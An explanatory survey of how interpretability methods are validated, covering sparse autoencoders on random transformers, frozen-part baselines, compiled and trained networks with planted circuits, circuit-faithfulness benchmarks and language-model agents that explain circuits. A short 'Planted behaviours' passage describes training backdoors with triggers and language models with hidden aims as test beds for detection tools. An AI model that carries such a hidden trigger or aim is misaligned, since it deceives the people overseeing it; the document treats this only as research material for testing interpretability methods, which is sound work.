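An explanation can score higher on a trained network than on random ones without being the only explanation that fits. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. An explanation that uses only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that uses only B. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, but the explanation that uses only B still predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the explanation that uses only A. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the most common interpretability tasks have this kind of ambiguity.

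### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network test to SAEs. Transformers are the standard design for language models, and the researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each normal model and on four altered versions:

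- **All weights random:** Random numbers replace all the weights, including the embeddings, but keep the mean and variance of each original weight matrix.
- **Trained embeddings kept:** Random numbers replace all the weights except those that convert tokens to vectors and back.
- **Before training:** The model has the weights it started with.
- **Noise control:** The model keeps its trained weights, but a token gets a new random vector every time it appears.

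For each SAE, 100 latents were scored with the fuzzing test, in which a language model uses an explanation to judge which tokens activate a latent. In the largest model, the AUC curves for the normal model and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the normal one. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

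Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for normal and random models. The fuzzing score was insensitive to SAE quality as well. On the one-billion-parameter model, a very small SAE with four active latents reconstructed activations much less accurately than the standard SAE but had similar fuzzing scores.

One measure did distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues added up a latent's activation on each distinct token in its top-activating examples and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise this way.

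The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone does not distinguish a trained model from the control. Entropy and fuzzing score together are more informative. In the random versions of the largest model, latents that fired on many different tokens tended to have worse explanations, while the trained model had some that fired on many tokens and still matched their explanations well. This difference is not visible in the average fuzzing score.

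### Word identity in random networks

Several people who work on SAEs responded to these results in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One pointed out that SAEs on random networks still learn latents for single tokens, which are the easiest kind for a language model to explain. Another blamed the evaluation methods and expected latents from random networks to be much worse.

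Heap and colleagues' published examples support the first point. In the model before training, three sampled latents fired on "trainers", "papers" and "Fest" in their top examples. Bricken and colleagues had also found latents for tokens such as "span" and "nature" in their random one-layer model. The model's other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them.

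A random layer can preserve word identity because multiplying by a matrix keeps sums intact. Suppose an activation vector is x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, where each direction d stands for a token and each f is its strength. After multiplication by a random matrix W, it becomes:

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂)

The directions have changed but the strengths haven't, so an SAE may be able to find the same latents. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which could add structure. When Heap and colleagues passed data through small random networks, SAEs could represent the outputs with fewer active latents than the inputs, even when the inputs were pure noise. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

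The noise control also suggests that word identity matters. It has trained weights but no consistent vector for each token, and its fuzzing scores were near chance. The control is extreme, though, because its activations are barely related to the text that the explanations have to describe.

Word identity is therefore a good explanation of why random models score so well, but the score still isn't evidence of learning. "Fires on 'trainers'" can correctly describe a latent without describing anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs find more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more in them.

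Random networks should do worse on concepts that depend on more than the current token. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess transcripts in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. The positions of the pieces depend on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent that only identifies the current token can't represent them.

### Good reconstruction with few true features

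In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and tested the SAE instead. They began with synthetic data built from 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They set the SAEs to match the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. For each true feature, the researchers found the latent with the highest cosine similarity.

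When every feature was equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. This difference in recovery could not be detected from how well the designs reconstructed the data.

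The low recovery rates seem less surprising given how unevenly the features fire. With the range of frequencies in the experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. The SAEs recovered mainly common features, so they missed a much smaller share of the firings than of the features. They still missed a lot, and the feature a safety researcher is looking for may be rare.

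The results also depend on the setup. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the direction of an absent feature typically picks up nearly half as much signal from the active features as a present feature produces. In SynthSAEBench, the larger synthetic test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the figure is about a fifth. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on that benchmark, and TopK again recovered features best and Matryoshka worst, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best. The ranking therefore depends on more than the designs themselves. The two studies scored recovery differently, and their training settings may also have differed.

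### SAEs with frozen parts

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions that could learn only some of their parts. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when and how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder, which contains the latents' directions. There were three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** The directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns normally.
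- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns normally.
- **Frozen Encoder:** The encoder's weights are random and never change, but the SAE learns the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but its three comparisons don't all use the same baseline:

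| Score | Baseline | Baseline's score | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | Frozen Decoder | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.73 | 0.72 |

All these figures are for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every evaluation. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored only 0.66 on sparse probing, and the Frozen Decoder scored only 0.55 on causal editing, where an intervention that does nothing would score 0.5.

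The Frozen Decoder that scored 0.69 on sparse probing used random directions drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations, so they were more likely to point where the activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, the score was 0.67.

### How random is the soft-frozen baseline?

Training can still change a direction substantially if the direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction of length 1 can have a component of 0.8 along its starting point and 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature, so training could raise this similarity to about 0.6 within the limit. The fully trained SAEs in Chanin's synthetic tests had average similarities of 0.56 to 0.79 with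 the true features.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to point exactly at a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6 between a latent and the feature, which may be enough for the latent to be useful.

They also tried stricter limits, which give better evidence. The table adds the largest component that a direction can learn under each limit. All the SAEs in the table started from uniformly random directions.

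| Minimum similarity to start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

With a limit of 0.95, causal editing still scored 0.681, so a high score doesn't require accurate directions. When the directions were held fixed, the score fell to 0.562. Most of the first score's margin above 0.5 therefore depends on training the directions, even if training moves them only a little.

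Sparse probing shows no such pattern, probably because it doesn't use the directions. Like automated interpretation, it depends only on when latents fire. In the first two baselines, the encoder can still learn when latents should fire. Their high scores therefore show that the two tests can't detect bad directions, but not that the tests give high scores to random firing patterns.

The Frozen Encoder is the relevant baseline for those tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation, where guessing gives 0.5. Its sparse probing score was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. A score of 0.64 is still well above chance, perhaps because the test can use the best of 73,728 latents for each concept.

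### Close scores and equal scores

Korznikov and colleagues also tested layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. On Llama, the best BatchTopK baseline scored 0.75 on sparse probing, compared with 0.77 for the trained SAE, and 0.52 on causal editing, compared with 0.53. The editing result is uninformative because even the trained SAE barely beat an intervention that does nothing. The same is true of layer 19 in Gemma, where the trained SAE scored 0.51 on editing.

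The trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They also scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three training runs per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. Chanin's smallest reliable gap between a single pair of scores on one-latent sparse probing was 0.035, slightly more than the 0.03 gap in the abstract.

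The evidence better supports a criticism of the scores than a conclusion about SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded in the abstract of an earlier version that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version concludes instead that current metrics can't be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and states that this is not a judgment against SAEs in general.

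Training time may explain part of the similarity between trained and random directions. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that after 5% of its training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, while most of its directions were still close to where they had started. Its explained variance at the end of training was 0.86. They suggest that SAEs may get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions.

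Bright Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that an SAE's directions can keep improving long after reconstruction has levelled off. Liu trained SAEs from different random starts and measured how similar their directions were. On a small transformer trained to do arithmetic, reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73, about 2.4 times the value for random directions. With enough training on Pythia-410M, it was more than four times the random value. This agreement between SAEs is hard to explain if their directions remain essentially random, though it doesn't prove that their latents are the model's true features.

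Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design, using the same data and several random seeds, and comparing them on each score separately. The comparison with the Frozen Encoder matters most for scores that depend only on when latents fire.

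## Networks with planted or compiled circuits

A random network is a useful control because it has no learned mechanism to find. For the opposite control, researchers build a known mechanism into a network and check whether a method finds it. SynthSAEBench plants known feature directions in synthetic activations. A compiled or specially trained network can contain a complete known circuit, meaning the components and connections that carry out a computation.

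### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates a short program directly into transformer weights, without training. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every layer reads from these vectors and adds its results to them. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens' vectors, while MLPs process each vector separately.

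The programs are in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match these parts. An operation on each token separately corresponds to an MLP. A "select" operation says which tokens each token should look at, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values it finds there. The two together correspond to an attention head. One program has three lines and calculates, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

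1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each token, that token and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks of the selected tokens.

Tracr turns a program into a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It then translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using hand-designed building blocks, and assigns these to layers so that each result is computed before it is used. Finally, it gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and writes out the weight matrices.

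For this program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer does nothing, because the program has no use for it. The first MLP then fills in `is_x`, and an attention head in the second layer carries out the other two lines. The last MLP also does nothing. For the input "x a c x", the values are:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
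|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens the head attends to | first | first two | first three | all four |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the third token, for example, the head gives each of the first three tokens a weight of 1/3, so it writes (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

In a compiled network, a researcher knows every variable, where the network holds it and which component writes it. The researcher can then distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses. For example, a probe can tell whether a token is "x" from the input dimensions alone, before any layer has run, but the attention head averages the `is_x` dimension, which is empty until the first MLP fills it.

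Compiled networks look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable keeps its own dimensions throughout the network, so there is no superposition. Someone could work out the algorithm just by looking at the activations. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard tests on these networks as a "minimum bar rather than a full validation" of a method.

They also made the networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" network still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original network. It seemed to represent the target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each position. The program therefore no longer described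 the compressed network exactly.

### Training a network to use a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *INTERPBENCH*, a benchmark of 86 new transformers, each trained to use a known circuit. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a compiled program, such as one that detects spam keywords or one that checks whether a word has an odd number of letters. The last network uses a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a model has to complete "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann".

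The training relies on interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Researchers run a network on one input, the base, but replace one part's activation with its value on another input, the source. Suppose the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a x c a". If `is_x` comes from the source, the program's marks become 0, 1, 0, 0 and its output becomes 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The new network should give the same output when its matching MLP's activation comes from the source.

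The alignment loss penalises any difference between the two:

alignment loss = difference between the program's output and the network's output after matching interventions

Geiger and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2022. Gupta and colleagues found that it isn't enough, because it never intervenes on parts of the network that match nothing in the circuit. In their example, a network that should calculate 3x + 2 has three nodes, and only the first is in the circuit. The nodes hold 3x, x and −x, and the output is their sum plus 2. For a base input of 2, the output is 6 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 8, which is correct. If the first node takes its value from a source input of 5, the output is 15 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 17, which is correct for an input of 5. The network passes the alignment test perfectly. But if the second node takes its value from the source instead, the output changes from 8 to 11,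 although this node shouldn't affect the output.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss:

strictness loss = difference between the correct output for the base and the network's output after an intervention outside the circuit

A third loss measures errors on the task without interventions. In the 16 networks Gupta and colleagues used for their main tests, interchange interventions on a part outside the circuit never changed more than 9% of outputs, and usually changed none. Without the strictness loss, such parts often had a clear effect. For 69 later networks, they intervened on a random half of the outside parts at once, so that these parts could not become backups for one another.

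They checked how realistic the networks were by comparing them with networks trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. For the "x" task, they compared the distributions of weights. They also removed the parts that a circuit discovery method had rejected, at several thresholds, and measured how closely the resulting accuracies followed those of an ordinary network, averaged over five tasks.

| Network | Distance from ordinary weights (KL divergence) | Correlation with ordinary network's accuracy |
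|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained without strictness loss | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Trained with strictness loss | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Training removes most of the difference in weights. The strictness loss may make the networks slightly less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between the last two rows too small for a firm conclusion.

### Scoring a proposed circuit

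When the true circuit is known, researchers can score a proposed circuit connection by connection. Suppose a network has 1,000 possible connections, ten of them in the true circuit, and a method proposes 24 connections, including eight of the ten. Its true positive rate is 8/10 = 0.80 and its false positive rate is 16/990, or about 0.02. Varying the method's threshold traces a curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, and the AUC is the area under that curve. As with rare concepts, the AUC can be high even when most of the proposed connections are wrong, as 16 of the 24 are here.

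Gupta and colleagues used this score to compare five discovery methods on the 16 circuits. The third column gives the probability that a randomly drawn ACDC result has a higher AUC than a randomly drawn result from the other method, with ties counting half.

| Method | How it chooses | Chance that ACDC scored higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Tests connections in turn, from the output backwards, and removes those with little effect | – | – |
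| Subnetwork probing, nodes | Learns which components to keep | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | Learns which connections to keep | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates every connection's effect from gradients | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | Averages the gradients over several points | 0.56 | 0.099 |

Despite its name, subnetwork probing doesn't train a classifier on activations. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand showed no clear difference between subnetwork probing and ACDC. On networks whose circuits were known in advance, ACDC clearly outperformed the node version of subnetwork probing, but part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted a connection as chosen whenever the method kept the components at both ends. ACDC's advantage over the edge version is much weaker. With four comparisons, a standard correction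 for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

EAP may also have done poorly for a reason that has little to do with circuits. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained each network until it passed every intervention test. Small gradients would put EAP and other gradient-based methods at a disadvantage that they might not have in an ordinary network.

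### Interventions that mislead

Researchers can also test circuit-finding interventions on networks whose circuits are known. Gupta and colleagues replaced the values of network parts with their values on another input, their average values, or zero, and measured the share of outputs that changed.

| Part | Value from another input | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the circuit for spam detection | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
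| Outside the circuit for comparing opening and closing brackets (median) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

A researcher who set parts to zero would conclude that the spam circuit doesn't matter and that most parts outside the bracket circuit do. The bracket task is a sensitive test because its output is a number and a change of 0.05 counts as an effect. Gupta and colleagues offer two explanations for the effects outside the circuits. One is that zero is an unnatural value for many parts, which makes the intervention unreliable. The other is that the planted circuits are not entirely accurate, since a part outside the circuit can pass the strictness test and still contribute a constant that later parts depend on.

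Removing everything outside the circuit at once is an even harder test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all of these parts with their averages, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the "x" task, no answers were within 0.05 of the original output, though 84% were within 0.25. Training had disturbed the outside parts of these 16 networks only one at a time, so removing them all may have created combinations of activations that did not occur in training, which can make even a correct circuit look insufficient.

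### Faithfulness in ordinary models

Most circuit research studies models whose true circuits nobody knows. A common substitute for the truth is faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that mostly relies on this approach, using four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They define faithfulness as:

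faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (whole model − empty circuit)

Each term measures how strongly the model's output favors the right answer over the answer that would be right for a counterfactual input. If this value is 5 for the whole model, 1 with every component ablated and 4 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out parts that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, both calculated over many circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so it is higher for circuits that strengthen the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it increases with deviations in either direction. A faithfulness of 1.5 adds as much to CMD as a faithfulness of 0.5.

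MIB also includes one network with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained this network on the IOI task, following InterpBench's approach. They report its AUC over connections, which the table compares with the CMD on IOI for two ordinary models. The words in brackets show which values replaced a connection when the method scored it.

| Method | AUC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
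|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP (average values) | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP (counterfactual values) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The last method does well on both kinds of score, coming first on the known circuit and on Qwen, and nearly first on GPT-2. The scores differ sharply for exact patching, which did worse than random scores on the known circuit but had the best CMD on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it may miss the joint effects of connections because it tests them separately. The AUC also comes from a single small network, where even random scores averaged 0.44 instead of 0.5. A faithful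 circuit in GPT-2 is weak evidence that the same method would find the true circuit elsewhere, though the disagreement doesn't prove that faithfulness is misleading, since the columns describe different networks.

### Finding a variable inside a model

The other half of MIB tests whether a method can locate one step of a hypothetical algorithm. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, while adding 30 and 47 involves no carry. If researchers copy the carry variable from the second sum into the first, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such interventions that produce the expected answer.

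Distributed alignment search generally did best. It is the only method that uses the hypothesis to learn its own directions, adjusting them until interventions on them have the predicted effect. For neurons and SAE latents, Mueller and colleagues instead learned which existing units to include. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over the layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

| Variable | Alignment search | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation vector |
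|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Carry in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

The SAE latents did no better than neurons on most variables. The comparison is meaningful because neither type of unit was designed around the variable. Alignment search has an advantage over both, and Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods without supervision.

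In Gemma-2 2B, scores for the carry variable were no better than chance. Because the model has no planted mechanism to check against, these scores could mean either that the methods failed to find the variable or that the model adds numbers in some other way and has no such variable.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. Combining the scores of several circuit methods raised the best CPR for GPT-2 on IOI from 2.30 to 2.43. Another successful approach discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples of the data. None of the submitted methods has a score on the known circuit. For the continent variable in Llama, two non-linear versions of alignment search scored 84% and 83%, compared with 75% for the original version.

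Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods may be flexible enough to locate almost any variable, including ones that the model doesn't contain. An intervention can have the predicted effect because the search method, rather than the model, has learned to calculate the variable. Powerful probes have the same problem. A network with a known algorithm would be well suited to testing for this, since researchers could search for a variable they know is absent.

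### Agents that explain circuits

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can run experiments to work out what each component of a known circuit does. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, labels all 163 components of 84 circuits from InterpBench. Because each circuit comes from a program, Khan and colleagues could trace every component back to the variable it calculates.

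For each component, the agent observes the activations, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, with at most three attempts in total. It then assigns the component to one of five roles, describes what it does and works out the task of the whole circuit. Two language models judge the descriptions, and the lower of their scores counts.

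| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The baseline for the role scores is 0.44, which an agent would get by always choosing "mapper", the most common role (72 of the 163 components). The descriptions are a harder test, and the best agents got little more than half the available points on them.

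Human raters found that the three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. Testing the hypotheses was harder, and although GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, nearly half of its code failed. When Khan and colleagues gave the same information to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their fixed procedure, it ran a causal intervention on only 15 of 31 tasks but still identified as many tasks correctly. A correct explanation therefore doesn't show that the agent found it by examining the network.

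This is a bigger problem when the answers come from published research instead of a program. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain six circuits from the literature. The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but Claude could also list the components of the IOI circuit and their roles from memory. The agent didn't rely on memory alone, because when Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the experimental results with scrambled ones, its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the signal was noise. With less noise than that, its accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that it relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern.

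The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Researchers described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. In 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately might lose points for disagreeing with the published answer.

Haklay and colleagues propose a score for groupings of attention heads that doesn't need a correct answer to compare against. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The agent's groupings were also graded by how well they matched the experts' groups, and the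 rank correlation between the two grades was 0.74 on this circuit but only 0.03 on the IOI circuit in Pythia. The swap score can show that a grouping is incoherent, but not whether the description of a group is correct.

### Planted behaviours

A planted behaviour is a weaker kind of ground truth. Researchers can plant a trojan, or backdoor, by training a network to respond in a special way to a trigger, for example to misclassify any image that contains a certain sticker. They can also train a language model to pursue a hidden aim. In both cases they know what the network does but not how it does it, because the mechanism developed through ordinary training.

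Researchers can therefore use a planted behaviour to check only some claims. They can confirm that a tool has identified the right trigger, but they have no known answer for which neurons detect it, so they must use ablation to test a claim that 12 particular neurons do. Earlier work on image classifiers planted links between labels and image backgrounds to test explanation methods. Lindner and colleagues point out that planting such links gives only part of a network a known interpretation.

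A method's success on one planted behaviour may also depend on how distinctive that behaviour is. Simple probes detected hidden harmful behaviour almost perfectly in a specially trained model, but the same type of probe did little better than chance on models playing characters with false beliefs. The first result shows that the method can work, but gives little idea of how often it would.

### Whether results transfer to ordinary models

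The main objection to planted circuits is that they are too easy. The InterpBench networks are very small, each performs a single task, and their circuits are unusually clear-cut. In the network trained on IOI, an interchange intervention on a typical part of the circuit changed 99% of outputs, while parts outside it had almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 Small, using the IOI circuit researchers had found by hand and leaving out the first MLP. Parts inside that circuit had an average effect of 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for parts outside it, and some outside parts had a larger effect than some inside ones. GPT-2 may spread the work over many redundant parts, or the published circuit may be partly wrong.

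Khan and colleagues tried three of their agents on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and the agents' ranking on planted circuits did not predict their ranking on this one. Gemini, which had explained the planted circuits best, described one component correctly and seven wrongly. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because its activation indicated the answer. Claude described eight correctly and two partly correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. This is only one circuit, and Khan and colleagues had to write the reference answers themselves.

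Defenders of planted circuits can reply, as Gupta and colleagues argue, that a method which can't find an accurate circuit in such simple networks won't find one in a large language model. This is reasonable for many methods, but EAP's results are a reason not to assume it holds for every method. EAP came last on the 16 InterpBench circuits, where gradients were unusually small. In MIB, with counterfactual values, it had a CMD of 0.01 on both IOI and arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, as good as or nearly as good as the best method. A planted network can lack something that a method legitimately relies on. A failure is therefore the strongest evidence against a method when researchers can trace it to the method itself, as they can when setting a part to zero gives a different answer from replacing it with a natural value.

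### Several circuits for one behaviour

The other objection is that an ordinary model may not have a single correct circuit. In the 3x + 2 network, keeping only the first node gives the right output for every input, and so does keeping all three, so the two circuits are equally faithful. Choosing the smaller circuit would leave out the other two nodes, even though changing either one affects the output. Sheng and Fu cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who argue that structurally different circuits in a large language model can be equally faithful for the same task.

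Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models, using both EAP with integrated gradients and relevance patching. At the level of attention heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23. Circuits that EAP with integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the task did.

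They also tested whether circuits are consistent across a task's examples and specific to that task. With the first method, a median of 89% of the components in an example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's examples. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific, since ablating them mainly damaged their own task, but they were less consistent, with a median of only 4%. Whole MLPs take part in many tasks, so a circuit that contains them may be necessary for a task without explaining much about how the model performs it.

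The method used to compare circuits can create apparent agreement. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to write single steps of simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary version with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped a lot when a fixed rule broke ties, but much less when ties were broken at random. For example, if 20 heads tied for ten places, a rule that always takes the lowest-numbered heads would select the same ten in both networks, while random choices would share five on average. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline.

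In Sheng and Fu's experiment, some proofs require a combination of rules, and the circuits for these proofs include components absent from the circuits for the separate rules. Removing these extra components from a sparse model reduced its accuracy on the combined proofs but largely preserved it on the simple ones. Because this finding is about how removal affects the two kinds of proof, it holds even if other circuits also fit, and Sheng and Fu don't conclude that circuits are meaningless.

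Planting a circuit reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. Gupta and colleagues matched whole attention heads and MLPs to the program, without specifying what happens inside a head. One part of a head determines which tokens it attends to and another determines what it copies from them, and training can divide the computation between these parts in different ways. When a discovery method selects only one of these parts, the benchmark counts the whole head as selected. The correct answer is therefore known only at the level of whole heads and MLPs.
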